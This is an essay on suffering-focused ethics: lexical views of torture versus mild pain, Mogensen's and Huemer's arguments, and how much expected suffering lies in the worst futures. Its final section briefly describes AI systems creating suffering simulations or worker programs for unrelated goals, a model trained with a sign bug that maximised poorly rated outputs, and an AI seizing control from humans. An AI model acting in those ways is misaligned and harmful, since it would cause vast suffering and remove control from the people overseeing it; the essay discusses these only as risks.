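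An improvement has no downside only if it also leaves the probability of torture unchanged. With a break-even point near 5 × 10^-18, this condition is very strict, and nobody can estimate a painkiller's effects that precisely. Clara might respond that she has no idea whether giving a stranger a painkiller makes a hellish future more or less likely, and that the two possibilities cancel out. If that is right, relieving the headache is the better choice. If she has even faint evidence that one option makes the torture more likely, that evidence should outweigh any number of headaches she could realistically cure. Researchers call the difficulty of knowing an action's long-term effects cluelessness, and it affects her small decisions as well as her large ones.

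### When mild and severe suffering share causes

The headaches and the torture were separate problems, but many real causes of suffering are harder to separate. Ajantaival lists factors that may increase both s-risks and near-term suffering, including a lack of moral concern for certain beings, strong incentives to ignore harm, vengeful or sadistic people in power, and escalating conflicts. He compares these factors to a poor diet or a lack of exercise, which make many different illnesses more likely.

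Knutsson's example of a measure with several possible benefits is helping the victims of a war of aggression in a way that also makes them better able to defend themselves. This would relieve suffering now and might discourage later aggressors, which matters because conflict is perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks. He suggests that reducing poverty and oppression might also make future conflicts less dangerous.

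If such connections are strong, someone who ignored present suffering would miss some of the best ways to prevent vast suffering. But the connections don't make the smaller harm weigh more in Clara's calculation. Suppose that teaching people to take each other's pain seriously would prevent one in a thousand of the utopia's headaches and lower the probability of torture by 10^-15. Preventing the headaches contributes 0.001 *h* to the project's value, and lowering the probability of torture contributes about 220 *h*. If another project prevented no headaches but lowered the probability of torture by one per cent more than the first project does, Clara should prefer the other project.

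Reducing the smaller harm can still be useful to her in practice. Nobody can observe a change of 10^-15 in the probability of a distant disaster, but people can count how many victims of a war receive help, or see whether a law has made cruelty less common. Ajantaival recommends intermediate goals that people can measure and that motivate them better than an abstract risk does. Reducing mild suffering could be such a goal if it goes along with a lower risk of severe suffering, but that connection needs its own evidence. An aspirin for a headache in a utopia does nothing about cruelty or war, so it would be wishful thinking to assume that relieving any mild suffering helps prevent torture.

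Knutsson also considers an objection that doesn't depend on shared causes. Someone might say that a person in pain in front of us has an immediate claim on our empathy, and that it would be wrong to turn away from her to help distant strangers, even if doing so reduced more suffering overall. Knutsson does not accept this as a reason against a strong focus on s-risks, but he thinks people should devote significant resources to ongoing suffering. Clara cannot accept the objection either, since she counts each person's suffering equally wherever it occurs. People who find the objection compelling have a moral concern besides the total amount of suffering, so the claim about headaches and torture was not about them.

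### How far "almost completely" goes

The phrase "almost completely ignore" describes Clara's budget more accurately than her values. She still regards 10^19 headaches a year as very bad, and she would spend a great deal to prevent them if there were nothing worse to prevent. Given both dangers, she should spend practically no scarce resources on the headaches unless she has run out of useful things to do about the torture. This conclusion requires her to believe that somebody can do something about the torture. The non-negligible credence in the original claim doesn't guarantee that belief, because a person can be quite sure that a disaster is possible and have no idea how to make it less likely.

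The claim also weakens as the amounts of suffering in the two futures get closer. If one future contains 1,000 times as much suffering as another, reducing the probability of the milder one does as much good if the reduction is 1,000 times as large. Projects may often differ by that much. Baumann thinks suffering on an astronomical scale would probably exceed suffering like today's by many orders of magnitude, but he supports only a moderate focus on the worst cases, partly because it is unclear how much future suffering lies in them. The case for ignoring the smaller harm is overwhelming for one headache per 100 billion people each year, and much weaker for something like factory farming, which might be milder than the worst future but could still account for a good deal of the suffering that people can prevent.

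## Can many mild pains outweigh a few severe ones?

By Clara's arithmetic, the headaches of a whole utopia are worse than the torture of everyone in one star system. By the same arithmetic, enough headaches would be as bad as any given amount of torture.

Some people think many mild pains can outweigh a few severe ones. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends the utilitarian verdict on a well-known case, that it is worse for an unfathomable number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye than for one person to be tortured for fifty years.

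The claim that enough headaches are worse than torture rests on two assumptions identified by the philosopher Magnus Vinding. The first is that a real number can represent how bad any painful state is, and the second is that total badness grows in proportion to the number of such states. If both hold, enough headaches will outweigh the torture, however small the number for each headache. In *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, Vinding (2022) suspects that people accept these assumptions because they are used to adding things like money, where 100 people with a dollar each have as much as one person with 100 dollars. But a pain that someone rates at 100 isn't made up of 100 pains rated at 1, so the badness of many mild pains may not add up in the same way.

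### A near-perfect paradise and a small hell

Critics of the suffering-only view use Clara's arithmetic against it. They imagine a near-perfect paradise, where a very large number of extremely happy people each have one slight pain, and a small hell, where far fewer people have lives as bad as lives can be. If 10^30 people in the paradise each feel one pinprick a year, and a pinprick is as bad as one second of headache, together they suffer about 2.8 × 10^26 headache-hours a year. That is roughly three billion times as much suffering as ten billion people would endure under constant torture, so Clara has to prefer the hell.

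In *Comparing repugnant conclusions*, an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding first replies that a pinprick need not involve suffering. Someone in bliss might feel one without her experience as a whole becoming unpleasant, and a fall from 100 units of pleasure to 99 is not suffering at all. The objection needs moments at which each person's overall state is negative, as in the series +100, +100, −1, +100. Such moments make the paradise slightly less perfect, but they don't change Clara's verdict, because only the −1s enter her total and the critic can stipulate any number of them.

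Vinding then constructs a matching case against classical utilitarianism. Everyone in a vast population enjoys 100 units of pleasure, except for a brief moment at 99. Suppose that creating a smaller population of maximally hellish lives would raise every 99 to 100. If the first population is large enough, a classical utilitarian has to approve of creating the hellish lives. Vinding finds this more repugnant than Clara's choice, because it creates a hell where nobody was suffering, while Clara at least reduces suffering. Giving suffering more weight only increases the population required. If suffering counts 1,000 times as much as happiness, the blissful population has to be 1,000 times larger before its extra pleasure outweighs the hell.

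This is a problem for classical utilitarians, but it doesn't solve Clara's problem. Vinding himself calls replacing the paradise with the hell "unacceptably implausible", and he takes the case as a reason to stop counting mild and severe pains in the same sum.

### A threshold of severity

David thinks that suffering beyond a certain severity outweighs any amount of milder suffering and any amount of happiness. His view is called lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, a term that Mogensen (2022) uses in *The weight of suffering* and takes from Ord.

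Unlike Clara, David can let happiness outweigh suffering that falls below the threshold, so he may think the utopia with headaches is better than an empty universe. But if he has to choose between preventing all those headaches and preventing the torture of one person, he prevents the torture. Clara gives the headaches almost no weight when she compares them with a future of vast suffering, because that future is about 10^17 times worse. David ignores them entirely unless his options involve exactly equal amounts of torture, in which case the headaches break the tie.

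Much depends on where the threshold lies. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* describes one based on consent, where a single instance of suffering too intense for the sufferer to consent to is worse than any amount of bearable suffering. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem, as Vinding reports, draws the line between discomfort and "genuine pain". A bad headache could well count as genuine pain. The headache utopia would then contain a vast number of the harms that take priority, and David could no longer treat it as a tie-breaker.

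### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen shows that David's view about happiness follows from five principles that many people find plausible. He states the view in terms of whole lives. There is a level of lifetime suffering so terrible that adding one life at that level makes any population worse, however many happy lives come with it. His premises are these:

- *Completeness.* Of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
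- *Transitivity.* If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Separability.* Adding the same people to two populations never changes how the two compare.
- *Severity.* Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living. (Mogensen calls this CON-RRC, because it is the contrary of the "Reverse Repugnant Conclusion", on which enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony.)
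- *Always outweighable.* If we add excellent lives to a population together with enough bad ones, the result is worse than adding nobody, even when each bad life is only just not worth living.

Suppose the severity premise is that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If one tortured life were no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives, then by separability and transitivity two would be no worse than 2k, three no worse than 3k, and ten billion no worse than ten billion times k, which contradicts the premise. So, by completeness, one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

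The second step brings in happiness. Let X be the existing population, Y any group of happy lives, and n a number of slightly bad lives large enough to outweigh Y. Writing ≻ for "is better than", we have

X ≻ X + Y + n slightly bad lives ≻ X + Y + one tortured life.

The first comparison follows from the premise that bad lives can always outweigh good ones, and the second follows from the first step and separability. By transitivity, X alone is better than X plus the happy lives and the tortured one. So if the happy lives are the entire population of a utopia, it would be better if neither they nor the one tortured person were ever born.

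Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. He thinks its greatest drawback is that it seems to favour human extinction, or the extinction of all sentient life, since some future people will almost certainly have terrible lives. He mentions two ways to soften this. David could set the threshold at suffering so abysmal that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. Also, a ranking of outcomes does not determine what anyone should do, because people may have other strong reasons to preserve humanity.

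In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding adds further ways to avoid welcoming extinction. Someone who thinks happiness never makes up for a tortured life can also think that murder or frustrated preferences are comparably bad, and so have a strong reason to oppose a violent extinction. Humanity might also reduce extreme suffering by surviving, for example by abolishing it in other animals. These points depend on extra values or on hopeful forecasts. David would still have his reason to welcome extinction if everyone freely chose not to have children and the alternative were a future with torture in it.

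Some people find David's view plausible without proof. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room, and a few citizens leave because they cannot accept the bargain. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child by using her. If the child lived in a distant country and her misery did nothing for Omelas, but rescuing her would destroy the city, he would no longer think the city's happiness can't justify leaving her there. Vinding objects that the child's suffering is far from the worst possible, and that talk of destroying a city invites status quo bias. He would instead ask whether to create such a world where nobody yet exists.

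### Which premise could go?

Mogensen says he cannot take seriously giving up transitivity. He also finds separability very compelling, because without it the value of having a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Completeness is easier to give up, since two very different populations might not be exactly equal even if neither is better than the other. But even without completeness, the argument shows that *some number* of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. If that number is ten billion, the tortured would be one in 10^18 of the 10^28 future people expected on one estimate that Mogensen cites.

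Like classical utilitarians, Clara rejects the severity premise and thinks that enough slightly bad lives are worse than any number of tortured ones. Mogensen thinks his argument may be a reason to accept this view after all. Someone could try to avoid both positions by saying that ten billion tortured lives and a vast number of slightly bad ones are not comparable. But the remaining premises would still imply that extinction is not *worse* than a future with enough tortured lives, however blissful everyone else is.

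That leaves the premise that bad lives can always outweigh good ones. Mogensen describes a theory that rejects it, lexical total utilitarianism, which gives each life two numbers. The first measures how the life goes in deep and important respects, and the second how it goes in trivial ones. To compare populations, we add up each number separately and compare the second totals only if the first are equal. If an excellent life is (1, 0), a tortured life (−3, 0) and a slightly bad life (0, −1), then any number of slightly bad lives is less bad than one tortured life. But four excellent lives outweigh the tortured one, because their first total is 4 − 3 = 1, which is positive.

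Someone who wants torture to take priority over headaches can therefore avoid David's view of happiness, but must then accept that one excellent life justifies any number of lives that are just barely not worth living. Mogensen points out that whether the world as a whole is good could depend on this. There are perhaps 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens alive at any time. If their lives are slightly worse than not worth living, together they could outweigh all human happiness, unless some goods can't be outweighed by any number of slightly bad lives.

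### Many small steps

The most common objection to lexical views challenges the severity premise. It starts with one person being tortured for an hour. If two people instead had an hour of pain that was only 10 per cent less intense, most of us would call that worse. The same seems true if we double the number again and reduce the intensity by another 10 per cent. Suppose torture has an intensity of 1,000 and a headache 1. After 66 such steps, the pain is no worse than a headache, and about 7 × 10^19 people have it for an hour. If each step makes things worse, those headaches are together worse than the torture. The headache utopia would produce that many headache-hours in less than two years.

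Philosophers use the same kind of sequence to argue that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefansson describe Derek Parfit's response that neighbouring populations in the sequence are only "imprecisely equally good". If no step is definitely an improvement, the last population need not be better than the first.

It seems that David has to find a point in the sequence where a tiny difference in intensity outweighs any difference in numbers. Vinding (2020) denies this in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, using a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. One bad is *strongly* inferior to another if a single instance of it is worse than any number of the other. It is *weakly* inferior if some number of instances of it is worse than any number of the other. Suppose three seconds of torture are worse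 than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. We can then compare four bads in order: a stubbed toe, one second of torture, two seconds and three seconds. Enough stubbed toes are worse than one second of torture, enough single seconds are worse than a two-second episode, and enough two-second episodes are worse than a three-second one. Yet no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds. The comparisons don't combine because it takes several single seconds to outweigh a two-second episode, and no number of stubbed toes can outweigh that much torture.

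The reply is valid, but Mogensen's first step suggests that it requires giving up separability. If the seconds of torture can belong to different people, then one person's second is no worse than, say, a million stubbed toes, and by separability three people's seconds are no worse than three million stubbed toes. To avoid this conclusion, David must accept that how much one person's torture matters depends on whether strangers elsewhere are being tortured too. Barrington (2022) argues more generally in *Deontological decision theory* that, given modest further assumptions, separability rules out the view that some amount of one good is better than any amount of another.

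Vinding also allows a version in which one person must endure all three seconds. David can then keep separability between people, but the sudden jump returns. If a two-second episode is no worse than a million stubbed toes, then a billion such episodes are no worse than a million billion stubbed toes. One three-second episode is worse than that, so extending one person's episode by a second would matter more than sparing any number of other people a two-second episode.

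In his 2022 essay on mild discomfort and unbearable suffering, Vinding collects other replies. One accepts a jump but argues that it is less strange than it seems. Most people think that any unpleasant experience, however slight, is worse than any number of neutral ones. Severe pain might likewise involve a new kind of badness that begins at zero and grows gradually, perhaps because different brain circuits produce it. The comparison only partly helps, because a neutral experience is not bad at all, while the pain just below David's threshold is already very bad.

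Another reply is that each extra mild pain adds less badness than the one before. If the first headache counts as 1, the second as a half, the third as a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2, so a torture that counts as 3 is worse than any number of headaches. One objection is that the millionth person's headache hurts as much as the first person's. Vinding suggests that headaches could add up normally when we compare them with other headaches, and add less and less only when we compare them with more intense pain.

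David prefers to treat statements about what is worse as true to a degree, an idea he takes from Knutsson. In a sequence of 100 steps, it might be true only to degree 0.01 that each pain is lexically worse than the next. If the degrees add up, it is completely true that the first pain is lexically worse than the last. David then needs no sharp line, but he still has to decide how to treat a pain that is lexically worse than headaches to degree 0.5.

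### Can people judge such large numbers?

David may resist the sequence only because nobody can imagine 7 × 10^19 headaches. Psychologists call this insensitivity to numbers scope neglect, and in experiments people often give no more money to help a large group than a small one with the same problem. Vinding (2022) answers in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* that people also fail to imagine how bad extreme suffering is. He quotes Jacobo Timerman, a torture victim, who called it "a pain without points of reference". By contrast, we at least know what a headache is like and roughly how large numbers work.

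He rightly adds that the experiments compare more and fewer victims of the *same* harm, so they do not test how people weigh mild pains against torture. Both biases could still affect that judgement, though, and nobody has measured which is stronger there. Readers can reasonably give the severity premise less weight if they doubt intuitions about huge numbers, or more if they doubt comfortable people's intuitions about agony.

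### Numbers still count above the threshold

On a lexical view, no amount of anything else outweighs torture. As argued in the forum exchange on small losses and vast suffering, this does not imply that small s-risks, such as a few torture victims in a galaxy of happy people, deserve the highest priority, because the worst futures contain torture too.

Suppose one future has a million torture victims and another has 10^27, a thousandth of its 10^30 people. The second has 10^21 times as many victims. If the torture is equally bad for each person, David should give the second future more weight whenever its probability is more than 10^-21 times that of the first. He and Clara disagree about headaches but agree about this comparison. He could avoid the result by saying that further victims add nothing, or by treating some tortures as lexically worse than others, but neither gives him a reason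 to favour the future with fewer victims.

Vinding reasons in the same way in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, a 2022 essay on lexical views in practice. He imagines a choice between helping a billion small animals, of a kind with a 10 per cent chance of being capable of extreme suffering, and a million larger animals, of a kind with a 51 per cent chance. The expected numbers capable of such suffering are 100 million and 510,000. Other things being equal, he would help the small animals first, even though they probably cannot suffer extremely.

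### Small changes in the risk of torture

Clara would rather abolish the utopia's headaches than reduce the probability of universal torture by less than about 5 × 10^-18. David has no such limit if he multiplies severe suffering by its probability and keeps his priorities. He should then choose to reduce the probability of torture by 10^-100 over certain relief for everyone with a headache, even if only one person were at risk of torture.

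Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a similar problem for absolute moral prohibitions. They discuss whether to kill a skier who is endangering several people's lives, when nobody can be sure he is doing it on purpose. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the problem to every view that gives one consideration lexical priority over another. He thinks there are three possible policies and that each is bad.

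The first is to let any chance of the greater harm decide, as David does above. Almost every action has some chance of contributing to almost any harm, so before fetching a painkiller for a friend, David would have to ask whether the walk made torture somewhere slightly more likely. Two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so mild pain would almost never affect his decision.

The second policy is to prioritise preventing torture only when the torture is certain. That removes the absurd demands, but almost nothing is certain, so the priority would almost never affect real decisions.

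The third is to set a threshold, say 5 per cent, below which ordinary benefits can justify a risk. Huemer's blog post *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* uses criminal trials to illustrate the problem with this. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to punish someone whose chance of innocence is above 5 per cent. Two defendants each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, so a court may punish either. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent. Each punishment is permissible whether or not the other takes place, yet carrying out both seems forbidden.

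A defender might apply the threshold to each possible victim separately. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the threshold is 10 per cent per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may have the city destroyed.

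Not everyone thinks the problem is fatal. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach argues that the critics have conflated different kinds of theory, and that moral constraints can still hold under risk. Vinding thinks uncertainty makes lexical views less strange in practice, because pain that looks mild from outside may be extreme, as with patients who wake during surgery and cannot move. If one in a billion of the utopia's headaches were secretly unbearable, there would be ten billion such headaches a year, and David would have a strong reason to treat headaches. He would also have reason to support research, international cooperation and many other things that reduce extreme suffering indirectly.

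This broadens what David should care about, but it does not resolve Huemer's main objection. Suppose David knows that a billion people have headaches, all of them mild. The smallest reduction in the risk of torture still takes priority over curing every headache.

Huemer's solution is to give the greater harm a very large finite weight W, so that a probability p of it has weight p × W. Vinding notes that a finite weight can work almost like a lexical one if the badness of pain rises so steeply with intensity that no physically possible amount of mild suffering matches the worst kind. Suppose David decided that an hour of torture is as bad as 10^30 hours of headache. He would then choose to prevent an hour of torture over a year of the utopia's headaches whenever his chance of success was better than 1 in 25 billion, and treat the headaches otherwise. He could keep separability and would need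 no sudden jump. But he would have to accept that some number of headaches is worse than an hour of torture, although the utopia would take 25 billion years to produce that many.

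## How much expected suffering lies in the worst futures?

So far Clara has compared only two futures, one with rare headaches and one with universal torture, but there are many possibilities in between. People might settle a thousand planets and take factory farming with them, or a tenth of a huge civilisation might live in slavery. If most of the suffering Clara expects is in futures like these, she has less reason to concentrate on the very worst.

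In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Tobias Baumann proposes ranking possible futures from worst to mildest and measuring how much of the total expected suffering comes from the worst futures whose probabilities add up to 1, 5 or 10 per cent. For example, if there is a 10 per cent chance of 90 units of suffering and a 90 per cent chance of 10 units, each possibility contributes 9 units to expected suffering, so the worst 10 per cent accounts for half of the total.

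According to Baumann's *extreme outcome dominance hypothesis*, a small fraction of futures, the worst ones, accounts for most expected suffering. One test is whether the worst 1 per cent of futures contain more than half of expected suffering, and another is whether the worst 5 per cent contain more than 80 per cent. Baumann admits that any such cut-off is arbitrary.

He also suggests summarising the whole line with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and close to 1 if a tiny fraction of futures contains nearly all of it. Let S_α be the expected suffering that comes from the worst fraction α of futures, so that S_1 is the total. Then

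G = (2 / S_1) × ∫₀¹ S_α dα − 1.

In the example with 90 and 10 units, G is 0.4. Baumann suggests 0.75 as a possible threshold for the hypothesis. For comparison, he cites estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income.

### Two kinds of distribution

The amount of suffering in a future may be the product of several things, such as how many beings there are, what share of them are badly off and for how long. Baumann thinks it plausible to treat suffering as a product of many independent factors, including how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. Such a product roughly follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the natural logarithm of suffering follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve, σ, measures how much futures differ. A future one standard deviation worse than the median contains about 2.7 times as much suffering if σ is 1, 7.4 times if it is 2, and 20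 times if it is 3.

To find how much the worst futures contribute to expected suffering, we weight each future by its suffering. If suffering is lognormally distributed, its logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the weighting moves this curve up by σ standard deviations without changing its width. The worst 1 per cent of futures begin 2.326 standard deviations above the middle of the original curve, and so 2.326 − σ above the middle of the weighted one. If σ is 2, they begin only 0.326 standard deviations above the middle of the weighted curve and account for 37 per cent of expected suffering.

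Suffering might instead follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding an amount x is proportional to x^(−a). A smaller a makes extreme outcomes more likely. The worst fraction α of futures contains a share α^(1 − 1/a) of expected suffering. The formula requires a to be greater than 1, because otherwise expected suffering is infinite.

The Gini coefficients in the table come from formulas that Baumann gives. The other columns are arithmetic, not figures that he reports.

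| Distribution | Share in worst 1% | Share in worst 5% | Share in worst 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 26% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 64% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 75% | 91% | 96% | 0.97 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 10% | 22% | 32% | 0.33 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 22% | 37% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Pareto, a = 1.16 | 53% | 66% | 73% | 0.76 |

The Gini coefficient is a poor measure of how much suffering lies in the very worst futures, because it also reflects inequality among the milder ones. The lognormal distribution with σ = 2 has a higher coefficient than the Pareto distribution with a = 1.16, but its worst 1 per cent of futures contain much less of the suffering. This lognormal distribution passes Baumann's Gini test and fails his other two, so someone could accept or reject the hypothesis just by choosing a different test.

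σ matters even more, and small changes in assumptions can change it a lot. If suffering depends on ten independent factors, and one standard deviation in any of them multiplies it by about 1.9, then σ is 2. But the factors may well be positively correlated, since a civilisation with cruel values may also be bad at keeping the peace. If each pair of factors has a correlation of only 0.2, σ rises to about 3.3, and the share of expected suffering in the worst 1 per cent of futures rises from 37 to about 85 per cent. Negative correlations would reduce σ, for instance if only a civilisation that cooperates well can grow very large.

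### How bad are the worst 1 per cent?

The worst 1 per cent of futures could contain most expected suffering without resembling universal torture. These futures begin at about 105 times the suffering of the median future if σ is 2, and at about 1,070 times if σ is 3. If the median future had one farm animal in misery for every million happy people, a future with 1,070 times as much suffering could still have about a thousand happy people for each suffering animal.

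The torture in Clara's example was about 10^17 times as bad as the headaches. On a lognormal curve with σ = 3, a future 10^17 times as bad as the median is 13 standard deviations above it on the log scale. Futures at least that bad would contribute less than one part in 10^20 of expected suffering. So if Clara gives a vast-suffering future a credence of 1 per cent, she can't get that figure from such a curve and has to add the future as a separate possibility with its own probability.

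Suppose she does this, and the vast-suffering future is a million times as bad as the average of all the others. If she gives that future a probability of 1 per cent, it accounts for 99.99 per cent of the expected suffering. At one in a million it accounts for half, and at one in a billion for a thousandth. The hypothesis about the worst 1 per cent could be true in all three cases, depending on how suffering is spread among the other futures.

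### Differences that nobody can affect

Some of the variation between futures doesn't depend on what people do. Baumann points out that nobody knows how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. The amount of suffering could differ enormously depending on the answers, and the worst outcomes would then account for most of the expected suffering, but for a reason of little practical use.

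Baumann therefore prefers to compare *world states*, which describe civilisation at a particular time, including how powerful different values are, how well the main actors cooperate and what technology they have. He has in mind the time when civilisation settles into a steady state, though he also mentions the arrival of transformative AI, or a date 100 or 200 years from now. He assigns each world state the amount of suffering we should expect from it, given everything we still don't know.

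Suppose civilisation is equally likely to become peaceful or hostile. In a universe of ordinary size, the peaceful civilisation would contain 1 unit of suffering and the hostile one 3. There is also a 1 per cent chance that the universe is a million times larger, with a million times as much suffering in either case. If we compare futures as they turn out, the worst 1 per cent contain 99.99 per cent of expected suffering. If we instead compare the two world states, peaceful and hostile, the hostile one contains three quarters of expected suffering but has half the probability, so it does not dominate to an extreme degree, and the useful thing to do is to make peace more likely.

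This way of counting narrows the range, but perhaps not enough to refute the hypothesis. Baumann is unsure whether expected suffering varies between world states by more than about six orders of magnitude. If a factor of a million separates the mildest 1 per cent of world states from the worst 1 per cent, and the distribution is lognormal, then σ is about 3 and the worst 1 per cent hold about 74 per cent of expected suffering. If the factor is only a thousand, they hold about 20 per cent.

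### Wars, disasters and crime

Nobody can observe finished futures, so Baumann looks at wars, natural disasters and crime instead. Research suggests that war deaths follow a Pareto distribution, so he finds it plausible, though not completely obvious, to concentrate on preventing the worst wars. Researchers also often model natural disasters with heavy-tailed distributions, but disaster planners do not usually prepare for the most extreme ones imaginable, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. Police forces spend much, but not all, of their resources on the worst crimes.

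These examples are not equally good evidence. The figures on war describe where the harm lies, whereas police budgets reflect what officers can do about crime and what voters want. A police force might spend a lot on burglary because burglars are easy to deter, even if most of the harm came from murder.

Baumann then asks whether future suffering is different. Most futures may contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, which suggests that the worst could be many orders of magnitude worse than the rest. But deaths in war also vary by many orders of magnitude. He also considers present suffering, which is closer to the subject. He thinks it is unclear whether factory farming is by far the largest source, as some people have suggested, because of industrial fishing, insect farming and accidental harm to animals from human activity. He acknowledges that this comparison is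 about causes of suffering within one world, while his hypothesis is about possible worlds.

Given the uncertainty, he recommends that people devote a significant fraction of their resources to the worst cases and the rest to other futures. His model could support a stronger recommendation if σ turned out to be 3. The recommendation also applies to world states, and he thinks the worst cases are more likely to dominate when we compare futures as they turn out.

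### Fat tails can be wide

Even if the worst futures account for most of the expected suffering, there may be a great many of them. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding responds to the suggestion that efforts should focus on "a few rare scenarios where things go very wrong". His example of a fat-tailed distribution is wealth in the United States in 2007, when the richest 1 per cent owned 35 per cent of it, the next 4 per cent owned 27 per cent, and the bottom 60 per cent owned less than 5 per cent.

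These figures are very close to a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, whose corresponding shares are 37, 27 and 4 per cent. If future suffering followed the same pattern, Clara could ignore the mildest 60 per cent of futures and miss very little expected suffering, but she would miss nearly two thirds of it if she considered only the worst 1 per cent.

The top 1 per cent are also varied, since they include more than three million Americans who got rich in many different industries. Vinding gives an even more skewed example from a collection of American English texts, in which 135 words, only 0.27 per cent of the vocabulary, account for half of all the words used. If expected suffering were this concentrated, half of it could still come from 135 different catastrophes, and trying to prevent them all would require a broad focus.

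Clara should compare projects by how much suffering each would prevent, as in the earlier choice between curing headaches and preventing torture. Working only on the futures where most suffering lies may not be the best choice. Suppose a narrow project would cut suffering by one part in a million, but only in the worst 1 per cent of futures, while a broad project would cut it by half a part in a million in every future. The broad project removes 0.5 millionths of expected suffering. With σ at 2, the narrow project removes 0.37 millionths, so the broad one does more good. With σ at 3, the narrow project removes 0.75 millionths and does better.

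Vinding adds that we may be wrong about which futures are worst. Someone who works on a single scenario is unlikely to have picked the worst one, and the worst dangers may not yet have occurred to anyone. He also warns that people tend to act as if their favourite hypothesis were certain. This supports research and building a movement, which could help against many dangers at once. Broad work can be mistaken too, though, because uncertainty about the future also makes it uncertain whether a larger movement would help.

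So Vinding's reply gives Clara good reason to neglect mild futures without fixing on a few extreme scenarios. His reply applies less to a separate lump of probability on universal torture, because all his examples are smooth distributions. If that lump holds 99.99 per cent of expected suffering, most of it does lie in one kind of future, although many events could lead to that future.

### Why expect a vast-suffering future at all?

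In a 2017 talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel described three ways s-risks could arise without evil intent.

- **Voiceless minds.** The first artificial beings that can feel may be unable to communicate in written language. People could create huge numbers of them and never notice that they suffer.
- **Suffering as a means.** A powerful AI system with some unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, might run simulations of sentient beings to learn about aliens who could get in its way. It might also create worker programs for which pain works as it does in humans who learn not to touch a hot plate.
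- **Conflict.** Groups competing for resources may hurt each other's people or carry out threats, even if all of them would prefer that nobody suffered.

Daniel thought that s-risks were therefore "not much more unlikely" than human extinction caused by AI, and that anyone who worried only about extinction had the burden of proof. But an AI system could wipe out humanity even if no machine can ever feel anything. Voiceless minds and suffering programs require machines that can feel, and someone or something that keeps making them in large numbers. These extra conditions make such suffering less likely, perhaps much less likely.

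Other routes involve living creatures or deliberate harm. DiGiovanni mentions that people who value untouched nature might spread wildlife to many planets, where animals would go hungry and get sick as they do on Earth. He also describes a "near miss", in which developers make an AI system care about suffering but an error gives it the wrong aim. Something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug made the model maximise them instead.

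Many of these routes would probably not lead to a vast-suffering future. A civilisation that ran simulations to study aliens would run as many as it found useful, and might devote most of its resources to something else. The simulations might contain enough suffering for an s-risk on Daniel's definition, but not for a vast-suffering future, in which most beings suffer severely. A near miss is different because the AI system would be trying to create more suffering.

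A civilisation in which sufferers are the majority has some precedent. Mogensen estimated that 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, compared with about eight billion people. If most of those chickens have miserable lives, miserable farmed animals already outnumber humans. Nobody intended this result, and people went on farming after learning about it. The example is small, but it concerns the proportion of beings who suffer, while most other historical examples concern only the amount of suffering.

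### Many routes, and few people aiming for them

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues in *Non-Negligible* that there are so many routes to an s-risk that their combined probability is too large to ignore, even if each is very unlikely. If there were ten independent routes with a probability of one in a thousand each, the chance of at least one would be about 1 per cent. But if each had a probability of one in a trillion, the chance of at least one would be only about one in 100 billion. The combined probability of ten routes is at most ten times that of the most likely one, so the argument works only if some of the routes are reasonably likely.

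The routes are also not fully independent. *Non-Negligible* rightly notes that learning that digital minds are impossible would not remove the dangers of animal farming or tyranny, but it would rule out voiceless minds, suffering workers and painful simulations all at once. The essay's point that larger populations make astronomical suffering more likely helps Clara even less, because it also applies to the utopia with headaches.

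The main reason for doubt is that people try to bring about good futures and avoid terrible ones. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests in its profile *'S-risks'* that strong incentives, along with the tendency of agents to seek happiness and avoid suffering, might keep such risks low. It guesses that futures worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. It also describes a consideration on the other side, that a flourishing future may need many things together, such as happiness, justice and beauty, while widespread severe suffering is enough on its own to make a future terrible.

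Many people aim for a flourishing future and hardly anyone aims for a terrible one, although a terrible one would be easier to bring about. These good intentions will make little difference if a war, a dictator or an AI system takes control away from people who care about suffering. If those people stay in control, a terrible future would require them to overlook or tolerate suffering on an enormous scale, as people have with farmed animals.

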